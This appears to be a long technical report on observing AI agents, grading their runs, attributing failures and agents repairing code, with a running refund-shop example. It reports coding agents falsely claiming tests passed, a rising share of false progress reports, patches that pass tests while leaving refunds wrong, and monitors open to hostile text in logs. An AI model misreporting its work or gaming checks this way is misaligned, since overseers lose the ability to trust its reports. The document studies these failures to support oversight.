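Software can measure speed, errors and cost during a run. A clock gives the duration, the called service returns any error code, and the provider counts the tokens. But whether a refund is right, for example, depends on facts outside the run, such as whether the parcel arrived and which policy applies. *What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026) therefore recommends tracking every step behind a response. These steps help an engineer explain a wrong answer, but only once someone suspects it is wrong.

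With coding agents, the developer is usually the one who notices mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The study used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done, and kept 16,118. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for example by falsely claiming that a test had passed.

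In 9.33% of the episodes, the conversation shows the problem being resolved. Of those, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the developer, and the agent corrected itself without being asked in 2.99%. Some of the other problems may also have been fixed, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a repair.

The study misses silent failures because it records an episode only if the developer objected in the chat. It leaves out bugs that the developer fixed by hand without comment and bugs that nobody noticed. The 91.49% therefore describes how people and agents settled problems that people had already found, not the share of all errors that people catch. The shop's refund agent doesn't even have a developer watching it, and a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

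The rate of such episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving false reports of progress rose. Changes in models and in how people use them may both have contributed. Either way, an operator who relies on an agent's own status reports is less protected than the falling rate suggests.

### Finding ten failures among 2,000 runs

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's 2,000 daily refund runs, or ten a day, fail silently. A clerk who checks a 1% random sample reads 20 runs a day and finds a failure about once every ten days. A 99.9% target gives the agent an error budget of 60 failures a month, which it uses up in six days. The chance that the clerk's samples include none of those 60 failures is 0.99^60, or 55%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure on any given day, the clerk would have to check about 520 runs, or 26% of the total.

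Sampling runs by outcome lets reviewers spend their time on suspicious ones. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span starts so that software can decide whether to keep it. These fields include the operation, provider and model, but none of them depends on how the run ends. To sample by outcome, the system therefore has to hold the whole trace until the run is over, or for a week if the signal is a customer's complaint.

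Silent failures return no error, so keeping every run that returned one would miss them. The shop needs weaker signals, such as repeated steps or a customer who writes again. Suppose these signals mark 100 runs a day, and those runs contain four of the ten failures. A clerk who checks 50 marked runs and 50 of the other 1,900 will find about 2.2 failures a day, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of 100. This sample overstates the failure rate unless the clerk counts each failure among the marked runs as two and each failure among the others as 38.

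A model grader can score all 2,000 runs. If it flags 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of right ones, it will flag 48 runs a day, of which eight are wrong. A clerk can check 48 runs, but the raw flag rate of 2.4% is almost five times the true failure rate. If q is the share of runs flagged, s the share of wrong decisions the grader catches and f the share of right decisions it flags, the failure rate is

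p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the figures above, the formula gives 0.5%. But if f rises to 2.5% without anyone noticing, it gives 1.1%, so a half-point error in f more than doubles the estimate. The owners therefore have to keep calibrating the grader against human labels after release.

In a study by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 episodes in real logs, although its instructions favoured precision. A second pass with the same model rejected 46% of them. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. If the second pass was mostly right, nearly half of the first pass's alarms were false.

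As in testing, a grader may also miss the same errors as the agent. A crashed grader flags nothing, which looks the same as a day with no bad runs. Jarmak therefore separates whether a verifier ran on the right output from whether its judgement is good, and ties each verdict to the versions of the output and the verifier. The shop can test both by planting a few known bad runs every day. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a company that evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that monitors can also be attacked, because they read the logs. Hostile text in a customer's attachment reaches the grader as well as the agent.

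Checks against the system of record don't use a model. A program compares each refund in the payment ledger with the returns the warehouse registered and with what the customer paid. It covers every refund, including those made by agents that left no trace. Most of its false alarms come from timing, for example when the warehouse registers a parcel a day late. Errors in the records also cause errors in its results, and it can't judge whether a coat was damaged. Suppose it finds six of the ten failures and raises ten false alarms.

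| Method | Runs the clerk checks a day | Silent failures found a day | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 20 | 0.1 | Chance |
| 5% random sample | 100 | 0.5 | Chance |
| Half marked runs, half others | 100 | 2.2 | Failures that look ordinary |
| Model grader, then clerk | 48 | 8 | False alarms and misunderstandings shared with the agent |
| System of record, then clerk | 16 | 6 | Late or wrong records, and matters of judgement |

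The last three rows use invented rates, so the shop would have to measure its own. The comparison with the ledger is probably the best first check because it takes little effort and isn't affected by the model's errors. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it can include failures that nobody thought to look for.

### Naming the agent and the step

Once a failed run has been found, failure attribution tries to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. The formal definition in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) applies only to runs that have already been judged anomalous, so attribution doesn't solve the problem of silent failures. If the shop sent all 48 flagged runs to an attribution model as failures, the model would search for a faulty agent and step in 40 runs that had none.

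Who&When was the first benchmark for attributing failures in multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, according to *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). The paper also used 118 traces from the research-task part of the TRAIL benchmark, in which agents answer GAIA questions.

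*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, compared three ways of using a language model to read the logs. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, since that depends on what several agents did. Going through the log step by step was better for identifying the step at fault, because models had trouble finding details in a long text. A binary search through the log ranked between the two at identifying the agent. All three methods beat random guessing, but a random guess at one step in 50 is right only 2% of the time.

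A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This is much better evidence of what caused the failure than a reader's later opinion, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Results on the newer benchmark differ sharply between single-agent and multi-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and tested its method on 1,750 multi-agent runs. Some recent methods train a model specifically for attribution. One of these, AgenTracer, learned from about 2,500 labelled failures and is used for comparison in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution without giving the model the correct answer to the original task, which is closer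 to an operator's position. Its experiments also remove benchmark data that would reveal where the inserted error was.

The benchmarks differ on which step counts as the correct answer. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, while *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* looks for the earliest critical error. If the refund agent misreads the policy at step 3 and pays the money at step 9, the first definition picks step 9 and the second picks step 3. A score that requires the exact step would count one of these answers as completely wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts nearby steps, but steps 3 and 9 may be too far apart for that to help.

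*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single cause. Its benchmark records several annotators' answers with their reasons. Rejecting that assumption seems right for many failures between agents. For example, if one coding agent uses euros and another uses cents, changing either one's code would fix the program.

Attribution from real logs is also difficult for people. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers gave the same cause for 65% of 100 sampled episodes, and the model matched their agreed answer in 72%. The log did not show the cause in 27% of all episodes, or in 48% of those with a false report of progress. The labels describe kinds of cause rather than particular steps, so these figures aren't comparable with benchmark scores. The results still suggest that a better model won't be enough if the logs lack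 the evidence. Tang and colleagues propose recording snapshots of the project as well.

An operator should therefore treat an attribution as a hypothesis to test. Jarmak describes testing it counterfactually, by changing the suspected step and checking whether the outcome changes. At the shop, an engineer could correct the refund agent's reading of the policy and replay the run from there, with stand-ins for any tool that pays out money. The engineer also needs several replays without the correction, because an agent that succeeds four times out of five may well succeed on the next try without it.

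### Counting the agents

Operators can only monitor agents they know about. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning didn't cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. An inventory should list each agent's owner, purpose, model, credentials and tools, and how to stop it.

Hand-kept lists of agents soon go out of date. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) describes a product that discovers agents automatically and maps the models and services they use. Discovery can miss an agent that runs on an employee's laptop with a personal key, and the map doesn't show who is responsible for each agent. A shop can look for missing entries by comparing independent records. If the payment service paid 2,000 refunds and the trace store holds 1,960 refund runs, something untraced may have made the other 40.

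Surveys of how well organizations can observe their agents come mainly from companies that sell observability.

| Who commissioned it | Finding |
|---|---|
| Grafana Labs, with the research firm ETR | About 80% of organizations build or run features based on language models. 45% have built AI observability from open-source tools, and 25% use a dedicated product. |
| Dynatrace | 67% of SRE respondents already monitor AI models. |

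The Grafana survey covered 300 IT and engineering leaders, according to Estado de Minas' *Grafana Labs traça caminho para operações agentivas* (2026). Some respondents may have both kinds of tool, so between 45% and 70% have at least one. Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs* counts people whose job includes monitoring models, not those who can trace every agent. All these figures, and those in WanAware's survey about finding rogue agents, are self-reported, and none measures how many organizations can list all their agents.

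The missing count also makes other statistics hard to interpret. According to a CrowdStrike report cited by IT Brew, risky behaviour detected from agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as that from people. Without knowing how fast the number of agents is growing, nobody can tell whether the average agent has become riskier.

### Failures that no single trace shows

Agents that share a model can fail together. Suppose each of the 20 coding agents does one task a day and fails 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, five or more failures on the same day would happen about once in 70 years. An operator who sees five should look for a shared cause, even though each agent's own chart shows only one failure. The alert therefore has to group failures across the fleet by model, prompt version and tool.

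OpenTelemetry's conventions record both the model the agent requested and the model that responded. These records won't reveal a fault in the provider's servers if the model's name stays the same, as it could have when Anthropic misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests. A grader that uses the same model may get worse at the same time. The number of flagged failures could then fall while the real number rises, which is another reason to keep the ledger check and the clerk's random sample.

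Some failures arise only from interactions between agents. One coding agent might shorten a timeout to speed up a shop's website, and another might lengthen it to stop payment errors. If they keep undoing each other's changes, each agent's trace shows a successful change. The conflict is visible only in the file's history, so a useful alert would count how often a line returns to an earlier value. Jarmak warns that instrumentation can record the failure of each component and miss failures at the boundaries between them. Operators can write alerts for patterns that someone has thought of, but there is no general method for finding patterns that no one has.

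### Storing what agents read and write

Recording content can take far more space than recording times and token counts. In the earlier example of a 50-step run, the final record holds 100,000 tokens, or roughly 0.4 megabytes. If each span stores the full input that the harness resends, the trace grows to 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 megabytes. At 200 such runs a day, the traces take up about 2 gigabytes instead of 80 megabytes. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this duplication.

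Recorded messages can also contain customers' names, addresses and photographs. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out of traces by default, which protects privacy but removes much of what a grader needs to judge a refund. Snowflake's gateway stores prompts and responses where only people with approved roles can read them. Operators can instead remove personal details before storage, but this can destroy evidence, for instance if the agent sent a replacement to the wrong address.

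The shop could keep the times, costs and identifiers of every run for a year. It could keep full content for 30 days, or longer for runs that a clerk has marked. The 30-day period has to be longer than complaints usually take to arrive.

### The verdict on observation

Recording, joining and sampling traces are mature practices for ordinary programs, as are alerts about speed, errors and cost. The maturity ratings for agents vary by stage.

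| Stage | Rating for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording calls, and alerting on speed, errors and cost | Mature for calls through a gateway | A model call is an ordinary network request, and a tester can send a known number and count the spans |
| Joining traces | Partly solved | The common format is unstable, and handoffs between agents can break the link |
| Random sampling | Mature | The chance of selecting a run is exact, but small samples rarely catch rare failures |
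| Scoring results | Partly solved | Ledger checks are exact but narrow, and graders' error rates change |
| Attribution with one agent | Partly solved | Scores are near the maximum on one benchmark, with no comparable result from live systems |
| Attribution with several agents | Open | Annotators can defend different answers, so nobody can yet state what a correct one guarantees |
| Inventory | Partly solved | A gateway can list every identity that uses it, but not agents that go around it |
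| Detecting unforeseen interactions | Open | Alerts cover only patterns that someone has described |

The rating for recording has some outside support, since Tang and colleagues reconstructed thousands of episodes from logs produced by other companies' tools. Their work shows that such records are usable, but it doesn't measure how many calls went unrecorded. Owners can check for missing calls in their own fleet by comparing the traces with the provider's bill.

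## Self-healing of AI-generated application code

After an alert notifies the shop's owners of a fault, someone still has to repair it. Self-healing software would detect a fault, find its cause and repair it without a person doing the repair. The term covers both restarting a crashed program and correcting one that does the wrong thing, such as paying the wrong refund. Correcting a program is much harder because, unlike a restart, it requires information about what the program is supposed to do, in this case the right refund.

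### From restarting to repairing

IBM launched the autonomic computing programme in 2001 to make computer systems manage themselves. Its model of self-management is a loop in which the system monitors itself, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it.

Each stage of self-healing is simple when a server stops responding. A health check fails three times, a rule classifies the server as dead, and the system restarts it. Adding servers under heavy load and switching to a standby database work the same way. Engineers choose the response in advance, so the software only has to detect when it is needed. An unnecessary restart usually does little harm.

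A restart can clear an alert, but it does not remove the defect behind it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a generic restart loop can therefore pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark of IT operations, without fixing the fault.

Suppose a coding agent releases refund code that crashes whenever someone requests a refund for a purchase paid partly with a gift voucher. This affects one refund request in 500, or four a day. Restarting the server works until the next such request, but a lasting repair takes eight steps.

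| Step | What happens at the shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The error rate for refunds rises | A wrong refund causes no error |
| Reproduction | An agent creates an order paid with 30 euros by card and 20 by voucher, and gets the same crash | The test order crashes for a different reason |
| Localization | The agent traces the crash to a function that expects one payment per order | The function that crashes only received bad data from elsewhere |
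| Patch | The agent splits the refund between card and voucher | The patch hides the crash and skips the voucher |
| Regression test | The pipeline keeps the test order as a permanent test and runs all the others | The test checks only that nothing crashes |
| Review | A person or another agent judges the patch | The reviewer approves it without understanding it |
| Release | The patch goes out in stages | Too few voucher orders reach the new version |
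| Confirmation | The owners check voucher refunds after the release | The errors stop but the refunds are wrong |

The first four steps correspond roughly to monitoring, analysis and planning. Existing tools handle the alert well when the fault causes an error. For faults that cause no error, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media to find outages that ordinary monitoring missed. It could help the shop notice missing voucher refunds, but not refunds that are too large.

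### Finding the cause

In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find the root causes of 335 failures in three enterprise systems, using over 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. The best model, Claude 3.5 in a purpose-built agent, found the root cause of 11.34% of the failures. Depending on the task, a full score could require identifying the faulty component, the reason for the fault and its starting time to within a minute.

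Later results on the same failures depend heavily on what information the agent already has about the system. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites RCAFlow, which solved 34% to 47% of cases on the three datasets with a file of fault-handling rules, and 10% to 16% without its knowledge base. In the paper's own experiment, a program extracted rules from labelled failures in one deployment, and these rules raised the share of cases solved on a second deployment of the same system from 14.1% to 35.9%. A team with new software has no such history of labelled failures.

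*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, on 90 cases from eight datasets, including OpenRCA. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, using the GPT-6.1 Sol model and no prescribed method of diagnosis, ranked the right component first in 87% of cases. With cheaper models, Codex and two other simple harnesses averaged 65% to 77%, while five agents designed for diagnosis averaged 16% to 53%.

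One of the 90 cases suggests why. A shopping-cart service could not connect to the inventory service, which reported no errors because it was receiving no requests. One specialized agent followed the failing calls and stopped at the cart. Another matched the incident to a written procedure that didn't include checking the logs. Codex compared every service before and during the fault, saw that the cart's connections to inventory were being refused, and identified inventory as the cause. Bi and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that fixed procedures cause the lower scores. In a similar result, Gopal and Krishnan found that removing a five-step procedure from their prompt raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 22 when the agent had no rules, although the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

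The rise from 11% to 87% exaggerates the progress because the newer test is easier. Bi and colleagues asked only for the component, and they excluded cases with several simultaneous faults or no visible evidence of the fault. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on OpenRCA's systems, and Codex's first answer was right in 55%, 57% and 23% of cases. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases but found the exact set of causes in only 20.7%.

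An agent can also name the right cause without having confirmed it. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, the models connected a correct service to the symptom through a verified chain of events in 61.5% of cases. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 identified the right root cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. Guessing the right component is of limited use for a repair, because the agent still has to decide what to change inside it.

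Better models should help with some of this. In three passes over the same 90 cases, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and between 86.7% and 87.8% with Sol. Other weaknesses seem more persistent. Yun, Lee and their co-authors (2026) sorted the failures in 1,675 OpenRCA runs by five models into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the most common types occurred in both strong and weak models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

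### Repairing a running system

*SREGym* tests whether agents can act on a diagnosis. In each of its 90 problems, an agent must explain a failure on a live server cluster and then fix it. A language model compares the explanation with the known cause, and a program checks whether the system has recovered. Each agent attempted each problem three times.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Working repair | Both |
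|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

About one in five of Claude Code's working repairs followed a wrong diagnosis (the difference between 75.6% and 60.7%), as did three in ten of those by Stratus with Sonnet. Some of these agents recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus, designed for operations work, can undo a failed attempt before trying again, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its high repair rate. Undoing works well for a changed setting, but like any compensating action, it can't recall a payment.

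The agents did much worse on 13 problems involving less familiar failures, such as disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves. Claude Code got both parts right in 28.2% of runs, Stratus with Sonnet in 17.9% and Codex in 15.4%. On the disk problem, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. If the shop's repair agent made that mistake, it would add unnecessary code to a working program, and the disk would keep failing.

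Every combination of agent and model also diagnosed fewer problems correctly when Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless, unrelated faults in the background. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when they had already found evidence of the real cause.

Google treats limiting the damage and correcting the code as separate tasks. Its AI Operator investigates an alert, chooses a mitigation such as moving traffic elsewhere, and checks whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again. AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents, but a person must approve critical operations. A separate control system performs a dry run of each action and checks that it relates to an open incident. If the risk looks high, the control system sends the request to a person.

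In Google's A/B tests, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10%. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence, for the incidents they support. People still made the decisions in both cases. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report what share it mitigated correctly.

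Google describes automatic code repair as something it must develop, mainly because rollback becomes harder as agents produce more changes. If a shop releases 20 changes a day and discovers a fault in its voucher refunds after two days, restoring the old version removes about 39 good changes along with the bad one. Google's approach is to switch off the faulty feature with a flag and then have AI generate a small patch. The shop could likewise send voucher refunds to a clerk, who would handle only four requests a day, leaving time to check the patch properly.

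### False repairs

There is little direct evidence about agents patching application code after an incident. In *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, agents read logs and edited the faulty source file, and a program then checked whether the original failure still occurred. Three models with reasoning enabled repaired all five incidents, while three without it repaired one each, mostly because they never finished. Five successes are encouraging but prove little, since an agent that repairs 55% of incidents would still repair all five about one time in 20.

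Sentry, which sells error monitoring, reports in *Signal* that the code-editor company Cursor runs a daily automation to reduce crashes in its live product. One agent looks for the causes, a second proposes fixes, and a person reviews each one. Sentry credits the system with helping to cut out-of-memory crashes by up to 80% from their peak. This is a vendor's account of a customer's success, without a comparison group, and the crash rate would probably have fallen somewhat from its peak anyway.

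A false repair passes the tests but leaves the software wrong. For example, if a shop's refund code crashes on orders paid partly by voucher, a patch could skip the voucher and refund only the card payment. The crashes would stop and the alert would clear, but each customer would lose the value of the voucher.

Suppose half of an agent's candidate patches are right, and the tests accept every right patch and reject 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, the tests accept 50 right patches and 10 wrong ones, so one accepted patch in six is wrong. More generally, if p is the share of candidates that are right and d is the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

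(1 − p)(1 − d) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

| Candidates that are right | Wrong patches that tests reject | Accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 55.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% |

In *TestSuiteBench*, the best agent's tests caught 55.5% of planted faults. Wrong patches may be easier or harder to catch than those faults, but the figure shows how quickly false repairs accumulate when tests are weak.

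Accepted patches are most likely to be wrong when the bug is difficult. If only one candidate patch in ten is correct, nearly two-thirds of the accepted patches are wrong. Repeated attempts let more wrong patches through, as they do at any release gate, so the harness should limit the number of attempts and pass the bug to a person when it reaches that limit.

The regression test has to check that the result is correct as well as that the program doesn't crash. Agents don't reliably write such tests. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on those they solved, and many of the tests observed what the program did without asserting what it should do. The paper also describes a Meta system that filters generated tests. In one evaluation, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased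 coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations for production. Such a filter can't check whether the result a test expects is correct, such as the right refund.

The owners can also catch a false repair when they confirm it in production, if they wait long enough. If the fault causes four crashes a day on average, a useless patch has only about a 2% chance of running for a day without a crash. In a canary that receives 5% of traffic, the same fault would cause a crash once every five days on average, so the owners would need about 15 days without one to be 95% confident that the patch stopped the crashes. They would still have to compare the refunds with the original payments, because the patch that skips vouchers causes no crashes.

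### A software factory with a person at the end

*Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026), published by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, is one of the more detailed accounts of agents maintaining a widely used program. It describes how Vercel maintains an open-source library with more than 20 million downloads a week. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) and almost 800 pull requests (proposed code changes) awaiting a decision.

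The factory assigns a separate agent to each task, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix. Vercel first tried to design a single agent with several skills, but expected that design to be harder to maintain and debug. Anyone can submit text to a public project, so the factory treats every issue as potentially hostile. Each agent runs in a sandbox with only the secrets its task needs, and network controls restrict where it can connect.

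Grammel and Dodds follow one request through the system. On 24 July, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from a search tool.

1. One agent classified the request as a feature.
2. A second wrote a small program to confirm that the feature was missing, then a specification for adding it.
3. A third wrote the code and ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked to check that it worked.
4. A fourth reviewed the change and rated its risks as low or absent.
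5. Grammel read the evidence and the code, and merged the change.
6. The factory adapted the change for two older versions of the library. One version had conflicts, which an agent resolved in 17 minutes, and Grammel merged both changes after review.

After just over four weeks, the factory was writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests that Vercel merged each week, and more than half of those for one older version. It accounted for over 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 by early August, and open bugs fell by about a quarter. A team member approved each merge.

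These figures show that the factory produces changes its maintainers are willing to accept, but Vercel reports no defect or revert rate, so we can't tell how often those changes were wrong. Closing an issue also doesn't always mean fixing a bug. Vercel sorts runs into successful, flawed, blocked and manual, and uses the unsuccessful ones to improve the system, but it doesn't say how many runs fall into each group. Vercel also sells much of the infrastructure the factory uses.

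The factory covers the middle of the repair loop, from reproduction to review. It normally starts from an issue someone has written, but the shop's voucher fault would first appear as an unexplained rise in errors. Grammel and Dodds also do not describe a step that checks whether a fault has disappeared from users' applications after a release.

### When agents also wrote the code

Someone repairing an old program can often ask its author why a strange line is there. When agents wrote the program, there may be no author to ask and no document explaining what the program was meant to do. For example, a repair agent might find that a shop's code refuses voucher refunds after 90 days. The owners may have chosen that limit, or an earlier agent may have invented it, and the repair agent can't tell which from tests that the earlier agent wrote.

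Even a developer who approved the code may not be able to help fix it. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* cites the engineer Austin Brown, who calls this problem comprehension debt. An engineer can now release in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the code well enough to debug it when it fails overnight.

Recording the intent behind a change when it is made can reduce this problem. Vercel's factory attaches the request, the specification and the evidence to each change, so a later agent can find out why the code exists. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend that engineers approve detailed specifications before agents write any code. They also isolate the agent that writes the code from the one that defines the tests, but isolation can't supply a requirement that nobody has written down, such as a refund policy.

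The evidence on whether agents write worse code than people is mixed in quality and mostly indirect.

| Evidence | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A report that Clark and colleagues cite | AI-generated code has 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code | The kinds of code and task may differ |
| A survey that Clark and colleagues cite | 43% of AI-generated changes need debugging in production | Respondents' answers, not a count of faults |
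| Stanford's SWE-chat, in *Beyond Code Generation* | Agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities, and 44% of it survived into users' commits | 6,000 recorded sessions, not a controlled comparison |
| Google's 2025 DORA survey, in *Beyond Code Generation* | Organizations that use more AI deliver more software but less stably | An association, which may have other causes |

Leith found little difference between Claude's tests and human-written ones, but that result covers only tests. None of these comparisons covers years of agent repairs to the same program. Osmani's second-hand account of the factory that failed after about four months is the closest thing to a warning that code may decay under such repairs.

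If each repair introduces an average of r new faults, removing one original fault and all its descendants takes an average of 1/(1 − r) repairs, as long as r is less than 1. That is 1.25 repairs at r = 0.2, two at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or above, the average number of repairs grows without limit. Code decay will raise r as each patch makes the code harder to understand, so a self-healing loop that works in its first month may not work in its second year. A team can estimate r by recording which earlier change caused each new fault.

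### Whether a person should approve each repair

Many projects no longer require a person to approve agents' code before it is merged. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a provisional index of public code, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged pull requests by agents, though some of the people who merged them may have read the code without leaving a formal review.

The best case for removing approval comes from a different Vercel codebase, which contains the company's website, sign-up pages and dashboards. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that 52% of approvals there had no comments and pull requests waited an average of 29 hours to merge. Vercel introduced a model that labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and still need a person's approval.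 Styling, documentation, tests and similar changes can merge without approval.

Vercel first tested the risk labels silently, then showed them to engineers, and finally used them to control merging. It decided in advance to stop the experiment if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, so their true revert rate is probably no higher than 0.6%. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7.

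The comparison doesn't show that review is useless, even for low-risk changes. If both groups had the same revert rate, both reverts would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. Engineers could still ask for a review, and may have done so for the changes that worried them. Reverts also count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The one rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved. This is evidence that the label is useful, but also that reviewers can miss faults.

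The result doesn't apply to the shop's refund code, because Vercel would label a change to payments high risk. The model that assigns these labels flagged only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so the shop should also protect its payment files with a fixed rule, as Vercel does for some of its own files.

Approval is worthwhile when catching a wrong patch costs less than letting it through. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches half of all wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, the shop pays $240 for each wrong patch it catches. If only 0.4% are wrong, it pays $10,000. A wrong patch to the refund code could easily cost more than $240, while few mistakes in the colour of a button would cost $10,000.

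The calculation assumes that reviewers read the patch. For a repair, the reviewer should at least see the test order that failed, the refund it produces after the patch, and the rule that makes that amount correct. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another. By that standard, months of good documentation changes would not justify letting an agent merge its own payment repairs.

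### The verdict on self-healing

Restarting, rescaling and failing over are mature practices, whether a person or an AI wrote the program. Engineers can state when each will occur, software outside the program carries it out, and a tester can trigger it by stopping a server. The later steps of self-healing have different ratings.

| Step | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Mature for crashes and errors, partly solved for wrong results | Wrong results need a separate check, such as a comparison with the ledger |
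| Reproduction | Partly solved | A failing test is exact evidence of a fault, but few outside results show how often agents can produce one from a live incident |
| Localization | Partly solved | Independent tests show good accuracy on known kinds of fault, but no agent can guarantee that its diagnosis is right |
| Patch and regression test | Partly solved | The tests guarantee only the behaviour they check, and one accepted patch in six could plausibly be wrong |
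| Review | Partly solved | A merge rule can enforce approval, but nobody has measured how many false repairs reviewers catch |
| Release | Mature for faults that show up quickly | A canary treats a repair like any other change |
| Confirmation | Partly solved | Frequent crashes give a clear answer within days, while rare or silent faults do not |
| The whole loop without a person | Open | Nobody can state how often the repairs it accepts will be right |
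| Keeping code repairable through years of agents' changes | Open | No mechanism guarantees it, and long-term measurements are missing |
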